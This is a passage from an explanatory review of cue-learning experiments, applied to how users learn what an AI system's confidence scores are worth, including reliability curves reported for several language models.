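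All of these trials have to be at the 90% level. If the AI displays 90% on one answer in ten, the user needs to see about 400 answers:

| True accuracy at a displayed 90% | Trials needed at 90% | Total answers if one in ten displays 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 316 | 3,160 |
| 80% | 85 | 850 |
| 75% | 40 | 400 |
| 60% | 11 | 110 |

These totals apply only if the user always finds out whether the answer was right. A user who finds out for only a quarter of the answers would need about 1,600 answers to detect the gap between 90% and 75%.

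A user may not need as much certainty as a statistical test requires, but accepting less doesn't reduce the number of trials much. Suppose the user considers only two possible accuracies, 90% and 75%, and starts with even odds. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds in favor of 75% by 0.25/0.10 = 2.5, and each right answer multiplies them by 0.75/0.90 = 0.83. If the true accuracy is 75%, the odds will typically take about 32 trials to reach 19 to 1.

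Learning whether higher scores go with better answers can take even more trials, because the user has to estimate accuracy at two score levels. Distinguishing 90% accuracy from 60% takes 33 trials at each level, and distinguishing 90% from 80% takes 201, according to *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the MRC CBU, a British cognitive science unit.

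Users can learn faster by generalizing across confidence scores. If the log-odds line describes the AI well, the user can also learn about 90% from errors at 80%, and doesn't need 40 trials at every level. Changing beliefs at every score after one error is therefore a reasonable way to use scarce feedback. It misleads the user when the real relation isn't a line, such as when the AI is reliable at 100% and no better than chance at any lower score.

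### Telling the accounts apart

The three accounts differ most clearly in what should happen just after a confident error and after a change in the AI:

| Account | Beliefs after one error at 90% | When a useless score becomes informative |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Fall at high scores and rise at very low ones | The user learns as fast as a newcomer who starts with w = 0 |
| Hypothesis testing | Stay put, or jump when the user changes the rule | Nothing changes until the user drops the rule "ignore the score" |
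| Attention shifts | Change most for scores close to 90% | The user learns slowly, having learned not to look |

An experimenter could test the middle column by asking participants, right after an error, how much they would trust the AI at several other scores. Tracking gaze can help measure attention. Kruschke reports that how people divided their gaze among cues correlated with the size of two learning effects that the attention account explains. Weichart, Galdo and colleagues have since modeled how attention moves among cues within a single trial, which would give such an experiment more detailed predictions to test.

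Another 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers doesn't separate the accounts. Twenty-nine nurses learned from three cues with weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and ranked the cues correctly within 20 trials. When the experimenters reversed the weights after 100 trials, the nurses did not rank the cues correctly until the third block of 20 trials. Learned inattention could explain the delay, but so could simple error correction, because the old weights had to shrink before the new ranking could emerge.

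Average learning curves have a similar problem, since they look smooth when many people jump at different times. Biswas and colleagues' experiment shows how much an average can hide. Their 240 participants used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with 10 trials of each. After every trial, they learned whether the AI had been right and reported how accurate they expected it to be. They were judging the AI's overall accuracy, so the results are more relevant to baseline trust than to confidence sensitivity. On average, they updated at about half the Bayesian rate.

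Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) then reanalyzed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the reports had not changed after feedback. Among those that did change, the slope against the Bayesian benchmark was 0.95, compared with 0.49 overall. A report was more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected. These long flat stretches and occasional large revisions look like hypothesis testing, but people who update gradually and report round numbers would produce much the same pattern. Biswas et al. also simulated learners of known types and tried to identify each learner's type from 10 trials. They correctly identified 60% of the learners who never updated, but for four of the seven types they identified only 4% to 16%.

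Ten trials are also too few to conclude that someone is a poor learner. Suppose a user expects 90% accuracy, as firmly as if they had already seen ten trials, and the AI then gets six out of ten right. The ideal estimate is (9 + 6) / 20 = 75%, which is still 15 points too high if the AI's true accuracy is 60%. A user who updates at half the ideal rate would report about 82%. About 7 points of that user's 22-point error come from slow updating, and the other 15 would remain even with ideal updating, because ten trials are not enough to outweigh the initial belief.

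## Experiments on how people weight valid and useless cues

Ten trials are too few to show what weights people settle on, but many cue-learning experiments run for 100 to 400. In some of them, people gave good cues too little weight and poor cues too much. In others, their weights were about right, and people who had only one weak cue often relied on it too much. Whether people underuse cues therefore depends on the experimental design.

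### Several cues at once

According to Holzworth, the participants in Smedslund's 1955 study learned slowly and inefficiently, and they differed widely in how fast and how much they learned. The 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers is the standard example of mild flattening. Its participants gave the three cues weights of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, when the best weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. But they learned the order of the cues quickly. After the first 40 of the 200 trials, the weights were in the right order and their 95% confidence intervals no longer overlapped. The participants had more trouble learning how much better the best cue was.

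In a 1994 dissertation, Tsao found stronger flattening. Students tended to weight three cues equally, although the correct weights were 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The nurses in the other 1965 experiment had cues with nearly the same weights as Tsao's and ranked them correctly within 20 trials. Unlike the nurses, some of Tsao's students had to hurry and some received evaluations biased toward criticism. Both conditions made the equal weighting worse. In three experiments with 120 students, Schmitt and Dudycha (1975) also found a tendency to weight two cues equally, though many of their cues were correlated.

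Other experiments with several cues found little or no flattening. In 1962 Summers showed ninth-grade students three visual cues and found that their use of each cue was proportional to its validity throughout the session. In 1966 Dudycha and Naylor gave 60 people two uncorrelated cues, with validities of 0.40 or 0.80 for one and 0.20, 0.40 or 0.60 for the other. The participants' weights closely matched the best weights. Even so, Holzworth reports that adding another cue always helped when the first was weak and always hurt when the first was strong. With validities of 0.80 and 0.40, adding the second cue raises the best achievable correlation from 0.80 to 0.89, but the participants did worse with it.

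Uhl's 1963 experiment is also hard to reconcile with a general preference for equal weights. Eighty students each had 150 trials with three cues. In the tasks where the cues predicted the criterion perfectly, students did much better when the cues were very unequal in usefulness, and worst when they were slightly unequal. A preference for equal weights should have made equally useful cues the easiest.

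### One cue at a time

When people misuse a single numerical cue, they typically rely on it too much. Naylor and Clark (1968) gave groups of ten people 200 trials each, with cue validities from −0.80 to 0.80. When the cue and the criterion were positively correlated, people's predictions tended to correlate more strongly with the cue than the criterion did, and the difference grew as the cue got weaker.

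Brehmer and Lindberg (1970) found that students with weak cues did not pull their predictions back toward the average enough. The 54 students had cues with validities of 0.45, 0.70 or 0.90. They were equally consistent at all three levels, but their predictions were more extreme when validity was low, when they should have been less extreme. If a cue is two standard deviations above its average, the best prediction is 1.8 standard deviations above the criterion's average when validity is 0.90, and only 0.9 when it is 0.45. For someone using an AI system, the equivalent would be trusting high scores too much and low scores too little.

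This finding has exceptions. The 44 students in Gray (1979) also overused cues, but they did not overuse weaker cues more than stronger ones. In Björkman (1969), where the cue and the criterion each had two values, people on average overused strong cues and underused weak ones. Whether people overuse a weak cue may therefore depend on whether it is a number or a category.

In a 1973 experiment by Brehmer, 96 high-school students learned two single-cue tasks in the same session. They never had to combine the cues, but they still treated them more alike than did students who learned one task at a time. The weak cue disrupted learning about the strong one more than the reverse. Brehmer concluded that interference during learning explains at least part of why people use cues poorly in tasks with several cues.

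### Useless cues and rare ones

In 1973 Castellan gave 595 students one relevant cue and varied the number of irrelevant ones. Irrelevant cues reduced performance, most of all when the relevant cue had moderate validity. The effect got smaller over 400 trials but did not disappear. Castellan and Edgell published an experiment with 512 students the same year. They concluded that people given two cues paid attention to both, even when one had zero validity.

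The table is calculated from Castellan's results for students who received only outcome feedback in the experiment with squares, triangles and arrows. It shows how many percentage points more often the students predicted a given arrow when a cue had one value than when it had the other.

| Cue | Trials 1–100 | Trials 101–200 | Trials 201–300 | Difference in actual outcomes | Most accurate strategy |
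|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless cue (validity 0) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good cue shown with it (0.64) | 39 | 70 | 76 | 64 | 100 |
| Weak cue (0.36) | 19 | 8 | 17 | 36 | 0 |
| Good cue shown with it (0.60) | 40 | 63 | 65 | 60 | 100 |

On average, the students had stopped using the useless cue by the last hundred trials, but they still used the weak one. Their predictions varied with the weak cue about half as much as the actual outcomes did, so they used it too little to match the outcomes. But they would have been right most often by ignoring it and always following the good cue, and by that standard any use of it was too much. In the last hundred trials, students were right 74% of the time with the useless cue present and 71% with the weak one. Always following the good cue would have made them right about 82% and 80% of the time.

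The zero in the first row may also reflect individual errors that cancel out in the average. A square has no natural connection with either arrow, so one student might take it to mean left and another to mean right, which would make both less accurate. This could explain why irrelevant cues did lasting harm in Castellan's 1973 experiment. With a confidence score the errors would not cancel, because nearly everyone expects higher scores to mean better answers.

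People also have trouble recognizing that a cue is useless when it is the only one they have. In 1980 Alm and Brehmer gave students a single cue with no relation to the outcome, and many never worked out that the task was random. Two years later they compared such a task with one in which the cue's validity was 0.40, and 48 students behaved about the same way in both. According to Holzworth's summary, their explanation is that people strongly tend to use linear rules whatever the task, so what looks like learning about a weak cue may not be learning. Björkman and Nilsson call a false belief in a cue's validity a "cue illusion".

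Useless cues can also interfere with learning how often each outcome occurs overall. Edgell and Hennessey (1980) had 84 students predict an event that happened 70% or 90% of the time, while showing them one or three irrelevant cues. At 70%, students used the overall rate less with three irrelevant cues than with one. At 90%, the number of cues made little or no difference.

How often a cue appears also affects how much weight people give it. Bauer (1972) trained 144 students with two cues that could differ in frequency and validity, then asked them to estimate probabilities and to bet on one of the cues. The students underestimated the validity of the rarer cue, overestimated that of the more common one, and tended to bet on the common cue regardless of which was more valid.

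### Why the weights come out flat

Inconsistent responding matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Random error in someone's judgments reduces all their correlations with the cues by the same factor and, on average, leaves regression slopes unchanged. If the participants in the 1965 experiment had applied the best weights with the consistency they showed, about 0.90, their weights might have come out 10% low, at 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. But their weight for the poorest cue was 0.21, above the best value of 0.17, which random error doesn't explain.

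Averaging over people is harder to rule out. If 60% of a group used the best weights from that experiment and the other 40% weighted the three cues equally, the group's average weights would be about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23. These are close to the published figures, although nobody in the group would have mildly flattened weights. The wide individual differences that Smedslund found make this plausible.

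Prior expectations could produce the same numbers. People may assume that an experimenter has a reason for showing them each cue, and so begin by weighting all the cues equally. Anyone who had moved 60% of the way from equal weights to the best weights would also be at 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23. If this were the only cause, flattening should fade with practice, but the evidence for that is mixed. In Castellan's experiment, average use of the useless cue fell to zero, but use of the weak cue was almost as high in the last hundred trials as in the first hundred.

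Limited attention and memory explain slow learning better than they explain flat weights. *An investigation of the role of some person and situation variables* (2017) found that people learned better with fewer cues, with graphic instead of numerical displays, and with greater working memory capacity. Rolison (2009), in *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement*, also found that people with more working memory did better. But once people had learned the task, giving them something else to remember did not disrupt their judgments, which suggests that working memory limits how well people learn the weights, not how well they apply them.

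But someone short of attention might drop the poorest cue, which would make the weights steeper. In a 1972 study by Montanelli, 144 schoolchildren saw cues with weights of 2, 1.5 and 1 and relied mainly on two of the three. When Tsao's students had to hurry, fewer of them used the irrelevant cue at first, but this difference disappeared as they got used to the time pressure. A general shortage of attention also doesn't explain why weak cues interfered with strong ones more than strong cues interfered with weak ones.

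The remaining possibility is that people misjudge what cues are worth, and the direct evidence for this is mixed. Himmelfarb (1970) taught students the validity of single facial features, then had them categorize people from combinations of features. The model that best fitted their answers gave more weight to more valid features, but the students relied on the most valid feature even more than the model predicted, so this study shows no sign that people flatten the differences between cues. Armelius and Armelius (1973) asked 42 students to reproduce the cues' validities after a learning task. Most of the reproduced values were close to the true ones, but when the cues were uncorrelated, the students greatly overestimated the validity of the useless cue.

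A 1981 dissertation by D. K. Peterson removed inconsistency from the task. Participants set a numerical weight for each cue, and the experimenter calculated their estimates from these weights. Most participants tried weights more or less at random and never improved. The few who improved seem to have adjusted the weights gradually from one extreme to the other. The poor results may reflect difficulty stating weights rather than an inability to learn them. Peterson's participants could only state their weights, and Gray found that people's stated weights were less accurate than the weights implied by their predictions.

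A mixture of causes fits these results best. People seem to start by weighting the cues too equally and then adjust too little, and they have particular trouble reducing a useless cue's weight to zero. Without weights for individual participants, nobody can say how much each cause contributes to the average flattening of the weights.

### Outcome feedback against task information

People in these experiments learned mainly from outcomes, which may be part of the problem. Todd and Hammond (1965) compared outcome feedback with statistical feedback that let people compare their own use of each cue with its validity. Their 72 students did better with the statistical feedback, and adding outcomes to it didn't help. Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) gave 30 students outcomes, information about the task, or both, and found that outcome feedback made performance worse.

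In two experiments with 160 students, Schmitt, Coyle and King (1976) found that outcome feedback made people less consistent, while task information brought their cue weights closer to the best ones. In their own experiments, Holzworth and Doherty (1976) found that consistency rose sharply when there was no outcome feedback. The likely reason is that people who see outcomes are tempted to correct errors that nobody could have avoided.

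In an experiment with 972 students, Castellan found no systematic difference between types of feedback in the share of correct predictions, although he concluded more strongly in the abstract that no extra feedback helped and that most kinds did harm. In the last hundred trials, groups that received the cue validities, with or without a report of their own weights, were right 70% to 75% of the time when one cue was useless and 66% to 71% when both were useful. Students who saw only the outcomes were right 74% and 71% of the time, respectively. When one cue was useless, students who were told the validities over the previous 20 trials moved toward the best strategy faster at first. Castellan suggested reminding people that a cue is irrelevant, and otherwise giving them only the outcomes.

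*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) offers a way to reconcile these results. Most earlier studies with numerical cues had found that some kinds of extra feedback helped, while studies with two-valued cues had found that it didn't. The paper's three experiments show that extra feedback can also work with two-valued cues if it helps people infer which value of each cue goes with which outcome. Castellan's messages fit this account, because a student told that a cue had a weight of 0.6 still had to find out which of its values went with which arrow.

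Outcome feedback can work better than feedback on cue weights. In a 1992 study by Tape, Kripal and Wigton, 60 medical students learned to predict the risk of cardiovascular death from five risk factors. Those who saw the correct probability after each of 173 simulated cases improved markedly, while those who saw only the correct weights alongside their own did no better than a control group. But a correct probability is much more informative than an ordinary outcome, which shows only whether the patient died. An AI user likewise finds out only whether an answer was right or wrong.

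### Predictions for a confidence display

These results imply that people would make specific errors when using an AI's confidence score. The table applies to users who have no task information and find out after each trial whether the AI was right.

| Situation | Best use | Predicted use |
|---|---|---|
| The score deserves three times the weight of the user's own evidence | Weights of 3 to 1 | Weights of about 2 to 1, in the right order within 40 trials |
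| The score is useless and the user has useful evidence | Ignore the score | Trust answers at 90% more than answers at 60%, by an amount that shrinks but is still above zero after 400 trials |
| The AI displays 90% on only one answer in ten | Treat 90% according to how often it is right | Give too little weight to what 90% means |
| The AI is right 70% of the time and shows three useless indicators instead of one | Accept every answer | Accept fewer answers than with one indicator |
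| The user alternates between two AIs, one with an informative score and one with a weak score | Learn each score separately | Treat the scores too much alike, with the larger error on the informative one |

The ratio of 2 to 1 comes from the 1965 experiment, where the ideal weights for the best and worst cues were in a ratio of about 3 to 1, but people gave them weights of 0.41 and 0.21. Applying it to forecasts is an extrapolation, since none of those cues was a forecast. In the fourth row, an AI that was right 90% of the time should show little or no effect.

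The older results give conflicting predictions for a weak score shown without other evidence. The experiments with numerical cues suggest that users would raise their trust too steeply as the score rises. But an AI's answer is either right or wrong, as in Björkman's experiment, where people underused weak cues. An experimenter could test which comparison fits better by showing some users only two scores, such as 60% and 90%, and others the full range.

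System C from the first section is the clearest test of how people treat a useless score, because its answers are right 75% of the time whether they are marked 60% or 90%. In the first hundred trials, a useless cue changed the predictions of Castellan's students by only 4 points. With system C, the gap in trust between the two scores should be larger and last longer, because users' mistakes would nearly all be in the same direction. If the gap were zero by the hundredth trial, people would be learning to ignore a useless score faster than these experiments predict. Telling users that answers marked 60% and 90% are equally accurate should close most of the gap immediately, because they would no longer have to learn whether a higher score means a more accurate answer.

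## Experiments on negative and curved relations

Users of system C would have to learn that a higher score means nothing. With other AI systems, they might have to learn that a higher score means a worse answer, or that increases above a certain point mean nothing. Experiments with abstract cues suggest that people learn rising, roughly straight relations fastest, falling ones more slowly, and curves that change direction slowest.

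### Negative cues

Four of the nine groups in Naylor and Clark's 1968 experiment had a negative cue. These groups consistently relied on their cue too little, unlike the groups with positive cues. According to Holzworth's summary, this was apparently because people generally expect related things to rise together. In three experiments that Brehmer published in 1973, high-school students also learned positive relations faster than negative ones.

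Schmitt and Dudycha (1975), in *Positive and negative cue redundancy in multiple cue probability learning*, found that students learned little or nothing from negative cues. Eighty psychology students predicted a number from two other numbers over 150 trials, and saw the right answer for about ten seconds after each prediction. Half of them had cues with validities of 0.60 and 0.20, and the other half had validities of −0.60 and −0.20. Statistically, the two tasks were the same. All the numbers averaged 50, so a student with negative cues could have turned them into positive ones by subtracting each from 100. The sign of the cues accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in achievement between students.

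Even students whose cues both had positive validities had trouble when the best weight for the poorer cue was negative. This occurred in some conditions because the two cues were so strongly correlated with each other (0.85 or 0.89). The students' weights were closer to the validities than to the best weights.

People can use a negative rule if someone explains it. In *Learning of Negative Cue Validities as a Function of Statistical Sophistication*, participants had two negative cues, and detailed instruction about negative linear functions immediately and greatly improved their achievement. Participants with more mathematical training also did better on every measure. Giving the cues meaningful names can also make negative relations easier to learn.

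### Why middle values matter

Slovic (1974) tried to find out what makes negative relations hard to learn. In the second of two experiments, 54 students learned to predict one number (the criterion) from another (the cue). They learned a negative relation much more easily when Slovic removed the middle cue values, which were paired with middle criterion values.

Suppose the cue and the outcome both run from 0 to 100 and the true rule is "100 minus the cue". A learner who starts with the rule "same as the cue" will predict 10 when the cue is 10, see 90, and know something is wrong. When the cue is 50, both rules give 50, so the wrong rule seems to work. At 45 the rules differ by only 10, which the learner could easily put down to chance. Slovic thought people have trouble testing their hypotheses about the relation. On this view, the middle values are a problem because they provide little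 evidence against a wrong hypothesis.

Simple error correction could produce the same result without any hypotheses. In Li and Steyvers' model, each trial changes confidence sensitivity in proportion to the log-odds of the displayed score. For example, a user might start with the average sensitivity of Li and Steyvers' participants, 0.69, have learning rates of 0.2, and use an AI that is right more often when its score is lower. The user's sensitivity becomes negative after three trials if the AI is wrong at 90%, right at 10% and wrong at 90% again. With scores of 60% and 40%, this takes 16 trials, even if the AI is wrong every time at 60% and right every time at 40%. A trial at 50% can't change sensitivity, because the log-odds are zero.

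Hypothesis testing implies that middle values interfere with learning, while error correction implies that they merely waste trials. An experimenter could test this by giving all participants the same extreme values and adding middle values for only half of them. If that half needed more extreme trials to learn the negative rule, the result would favor hypothesis testing. The failure of Schmitt and Dudycha's students also favors hypothesis testing. Error correction starting from a positive weight explains why negative relations take longer to learn, but it would need very low learning rates to explain why 150 trials made almost no difference.

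Slovic's first experiment, with 83 students, varied both the sign of the relation and how similar the cue was to the criterion. Similarity was the main influence on learning. This could explain why two experiments with children disagree. In Björkman's 1965 experiment, twelve-year-olds learned to match lines of different lengths and did better when longer lines went with longer lines. But a child who copies the first line may already be close to the right answer under a positive rule. Eisler and Spolander (1970) controlled for this by keeping the total squared difference between the lines and their correct responses the same for every group. Their 21 sixth graders did about equally well with positive and negative slopes.

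Eisler and Spolander had only seven children per group, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, their result suggests that negative relations are hard to learn partly because people are tempted to copy the cue. That temptation would be especially strong with an AI's confidence score, because the score and the accuracy the user is trying to judge are both percentages, so the user can copy the score as an estimate without effort.

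### The order in which people try rules

Brehmer (1974) measured how readily people think of four kinds of relation: a rising line, a falling line, an inverted U and a U. People produced the rising line more readily than the falling one, and the U least readily of all. In a fourth experiment, people learned the relations faster the more readily they came to mind. In a fifth, people reported the hypotheses they were testing, and they tried them in the predicted order. Brehmer concluded that people draw hypotheses from a ranked list and move down it when one fails.

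Sheets and Miller (1974) found a similar preference in tasks with several cues. Their 80 male students learned linear relations better than curved ones, mainly because they were better at detecting the linear part of a relation than the curved part. The students seemed to start by expecting a positive linear relation and to look for curves only later. De Klerk and Oppe (1972) had described the same sequence in people learning a curved relation, who improved the linear part of their rule before the curved part.

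Knowing the right rule doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. In a 1971 experiment, Brehmer asked people to assign numbers to lines according to each of the four rules. They applied the rising linear rule most skillfully, then the falling linear rule, and did worst with the two curved rules.

In *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues use the results of many single-cue experiments to rank relations from easiest to hardest to learn: rising lines, other rising curves, falling relations, relations that change direction once, and relations that cycle up and down. They call the order tentative, and only one experiment supported the last step. The advantage of straight lines over other rising curves also depends on how the experimenter measures the cue and the criterion. In one experiment, it appeared only on a logarithmic scale.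 Similarly, a reliability curve that is straight in percentages bends in log-odds, so nobody can say which curves are "straight" for an AI user without knowing how that user thinks about probabilities.

Other results show that people aren't limited to a short list of rules. In 1969 Summers and colleagues had 64 students judge the age of simulated blood cells from two visible features. Each group of 16 had a different rule, such as a linear, multiplicative or exponential one. The students tended to start with a linear rule, but over 640 trials they generally came to match their own group's rule most closely. Brehmer (1975) found that 20 students could learn J-shaped relations, contrary to the hypothesis model's predictions. Either people's lists include such shapes, or people construct hypotheses as they go.

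The second possibility makes the model hard to test, because people could then arrive at any shape eventually. Busemeyer and colleagues also object that Brehmer never specified how people reject a hypothesis or choose its parameters, such as the slope of a line. But some recent evidence supports distinct stages. In a replication of a 2014 function-learning experiment, Seow found preliminary signs of sudden transitions in some participants, as Brehmer's account predicts when someone stops searching for a rule and starts applying one.

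### Reliability curves

A reliability curve plots how often an AI is right at each level of displayed confidence. For a calibrated AI, the curve is a diagonal line. The table gives invented examples of four other shapes.

| Reliability curve | Right at 60% | Right at 80% | Right at 99% | What the user must learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident but rising | 50% | 58% | 80% | Trust every score less, high ones especially |
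| Flat above 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% | Stop raising trust above 80% |
| Reversed | 80% | 74% | 50% | Trust high scores less than low ones |
| U-shaped | 80% | 50% | 80% | Trust both ends and doubt the middle |

Learning the first curve requires a change in slope and offset, from the average starting values in the log-odds model (b = 0.6, w = 0.69) to b = −0.13 and w = 0.33. The reversed curve requires b = 1.52 and w = −0.33. Accuracy changes just as steeply with the score on this curve, but confidence sensitivity (w) has to move almost three times as far and pass through zero. The other two curves don't fit the model, because a straight line in log-odds can't flatten or turn.

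Real systems have produced several of these shapes. In *ConfidenceBench*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often when its confidence was higher. It was underconfident on all four types of question, so its curve was on the other side of the diagonal from the table's first example. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence near 25% or between 80% and 100%, so its users would rarely see values in between.

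Flat curves are common among small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers were right. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when confidence reports bunched near the top of the scale, they carried no information about individual answers.

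For at least two models, the curve relating accuracy to confidence fell at high confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on questions from a prediction market, and all of them became more overconfident as their confidence rose. Claude was right on 70% of the 20 forecasts it made with at least 90% confidence. At high confidence levels, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, two models trained to reason at length, were overconfident by 47.9 and 57.1 percentage points. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, their accuracy at those levels was at most about 52% and 43%. The five models' overall accuracy was between 65% and 69%, so these two were right less often than usual when they were most confident. They may have made few forecasts at those levels, as Claude did.

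A U-shaped curve could arise from a model that underrates its guesses. On the questions in *ConfidenceBench* that no model could be expected to know, high-performing models tended to report 25% confidence, the chance level with four options, but they were right far more often than that. If such a model were also badly overconfident at 50%, its answers at 25% could be right more often than its answers at 50%.

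### The flat case

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time whether its confidence score is 80%, 90% or 99%. The table shows how many errors per 100 answers a user would expect at each level if they took the scores at face value.

| Displayed score | Errors expected | Errors that occur | Points to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 20 | 19 |

Subtracting a fixed amount from the AI's stated confidence would not work here. A user who always subtracted 10 points would interpret 90% correctly but trust 80% too little and 99% too much.

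Overconfidence should be easiest to notice at the highest scores. If answers scored at 99% are right only 80% of the time, one in five will be wrong on average, which is 20 times the error rate the score indicates. If answers scored at 90% are also right 80% of the time, errors are only twice as frequent as the score indicates, so the user needs many more trials to notice the problem.

A user who can learn only a single line would still end up with wrong beliefs. If the AI also displays 60% and 70%, which are accurate, and all five scores are equally common, the best-fitting line in log-odds gives beliefs of about 68%, 70%, 72%, 76% and 84%. This user trusts 80% too little and 60% too much, and still believes that 99% is better than 80%. More feedback would not help, because the line already fits as well as a line can. The user would have to learn a separate rule for high scores.

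### Which users should learn

Most users should be able to learn the relation when an AI is overconfident but its accuracy still rises with its confidence, because they already expect that direction. Busemeyer and colleagues note that people learn simple linear relations in well under a hundred trials. AI users would probably need more, since on each trial they see only whether one answer was right, not how often answers with that confidence score are right.

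If the curve is flat, users should learn that 99% is too high well before they learn that it's no better than 80%. Those who rarely see a 99% may never learn the second. In *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, Byun found that people tended to rely on prior knowledge when they judged values outside the range they had trained on, even when they had learned the relation very well. A user with long experience of scores between 60% and 90% may therefore treat their first 99% as more reliable than any score they have seen.

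Users should differ more in how well they learn reversed curves, and many of Li and Steyvers' participants did fail to learn a reversed score. Users should do better if they have mathematical training or mostly see extreme scores. Those who see only scores between 40% and 60% would have little chance of noticing the reversal. Users who give up the rule "higher is better" might also decide that the score is useless instead of learning that it is reversed. If the results on instruction carry over, telling users that the score is reversed should help more than additional trials.

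Few people are likely to discover a U-shaped curve in ordinary use. The best straight line through a symmetrical U is flat, so a user who looks for lines first will probably conclude that the score is uninformative. In experiments by Byun and DeLosh, people learned relations that change direction more easily when the cue values came in increasing order instead of at random. An AI's scores don't arrive in increasing order, but sorting a log of past answers by score might help users see the curve.

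## Experiments on cue names and prior beliefs

Unlike a circle on a card with a number on the back, a cue called "monthly debt" gives people a reason to expect a high or low credit score, because most already believe that heavy debts go with poor credit. A name can suggest both the direction of a relationship (more debt, lower score) and its strength (debt matters more than the applicant's age). In a 1984 review, Alloy and Tabachnik argued that judgments of how two things are related depend on both prior expectations and current evidence. Experiments with named cues show how much prior expectations affect these judgments, and how well feedback or instruction corrects them when they are wrong.

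### Names that fit the task

In 1975 Muchinsky and Dudycha had 160 students predict one number from two others. Some students were told that they were predicting a loan applicant's credit score from average monthly debt and average number of creditors. Others saw only the labels "criterion", "Cue 1" and "Cue 2". The loan names improved achievement and matching. They also improved consistency, except when the cues predicted the criterion very well.

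With the abstract names, students did better with positive cues than with negative ones, as in most such experiments. With the loan names, they did about equally well with both, probably because two expectations offset each other. The loan names suggest that bigger debts go with worse credit, which would have helped the students with negative cues. Students with positive cues saw the opposite, but they could still rely on the general expectation that numbers rise together.

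That general expectation is strong. Muchinsky's 1973 dissertation used the same loan problem and found higher achievement with positive cues overall, even though a negative relation was the logical one.

Names can also help people use a cue whose value is hard to see. Suppose an AI's score has a validity of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.6 with answer length, which is itself unrelated to accuracy. A user who discounts the score for long answers can raise its validity to 0.5. Statisticians call a cue like length a suppressor, because it removes irrelevant variation from another cue. In 1974 Muchinsky and Dudycha tested 200 students on tasks with a suppressor. The suppressor helped only when the cues had loan names and the task was fairly unpredictable. When the names made the relations illogical, students had trouble developing a consistent strategy.

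Hendrix and Dudycha (1981) gave 150 people 200 trials with two named cues and varied the instructions and how often the outcomes appeared. According to Holzworth, people with named cues in a meaningful setting could do very well without any feedback or information about the correlations. High achievement at the end of such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of learning, because people may have done just as well on the first trial.

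Meaningful cue names seem to help less with curved relations. In a 1980 experiment by Koele, 60 students given meaningful names for the cues were more consistent than students without them, but their predictions showed no better knowledge of the curves. When Koele questioned them afterward, they did know more about the task than the other students. Either they could not apply what they knew, or the questions brought out knowledge they had not been using.

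### Names that conflict with the evidence

Miller (1971) tested whether people could ignore a misleading name if they knew the true correlations. Forty-nine clinicians, 49 statisticians and 346 first-year students predicted the examination results of 90 students from three cues:

| Cue | Correlation with the examination result |
|---|---|
| Mid-term test | +0.48 |
| Essay written during the year | −0.32 |
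| Test of coolness in examinations | +0.18 |

All participants were told these correlations. Those in one of nine conditions were also told what the cues really were. In the other eight, the cues had false names or no names.

Every group except the statisticians had lower achievement when the cue names conflicted with the correlations than when they fitted. The statisticians were the most accurate overall, followed by the clinicians, the first-year students with some mathematics, and the other students.

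Even the essay cue's true name was misleading, since most people would expect a good essay to go with a good examination result. Believing this could greatly reduce a person's achievement. If the three cues were uncorrelated, a perfectly consistent person with the best weights would reach an achievement of 0.60. Someone who ignored the essay would reach 0.51, and someone who gave it a weight of the right size but the wrong sign would reach only 0.27.

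The correlations may have failed to protect the other groups for at least two reasons. First, people may not have known how to turn a correlation into a prediction. A statistician who sees −0.32 knows to predict a lower result when the cue is high, and roughly how much lower. Hendrix and Dudycha's results support this explanation, because people without statistical training could not use information about correlations to improve. But clinicians had probably met correlations in their training, and misleading names still hurt them. Second, people may have understood the numbers but not fully believed them, or slipped back into the familiar rule over the 90 cases.

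Adelman's experiments suggest that prior beliefs and effort affect how well people learn from feedback. Adelman (1981) compared outcome feedback with feedback about how the cues related to the criterion in a study of 60 students, with cue names that fitted the task, conflicted with it or carried no information. Feedback about the relations worked better than outcome feedback when the names carried no information, and the two worked equally well when the names fitted. In Adelman's 1977 dissertation, achievement was as low with feedback about the relations as with outcome feedback when the names conflicted with the task. Feedback about the relations did help in that case once Adelman took steps to keep participants highly motivated. In two small follow-up experiments, its effect also depended on the number of blocks of trials and on whether the feedback was credible.

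Misleading cue names can still be better than meaningless ones. Sniezek (1986) ran one experiment in which names suggested which of two cues was stronger, and another in which they suggested the direction of a single cue. In both, students learned the most about the task when the names fitted it. But in the experiment on direction, students with misleading names learned more about the task than students with abstract names. In the experiment on strength, students were more consistent with misleading names than with abstract ones. Warg and Brehmer had reported in 1982 that both fitting and conflicting content helped people learn.

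These findings are compatible with Miller's, because Miller mainly compared misleading names with fitting ones. Sniezek suggested that any meaningful name reduces the number of strategies people consider, makes a rule easier to remember, and can be reinterpreted when the evidence goes against it. It may also be easier to correct a clear but wrong expectation than to start with none, because someone who expects a rising relation and keeps seeing low outcomes at high values has an obvious alternative to try.

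Reinterpretation is harder when outcomes don't depend on the cues, because no rule works better than another. In a 1981 dissertation, Camerer studied a realistic setting in which outcomes depended on people's own judgments instead of the cue values. The participants became overconfident and used many cues and combinations of cues, which they had inferred from the names and from chance patterns.

### Advice, information and labels

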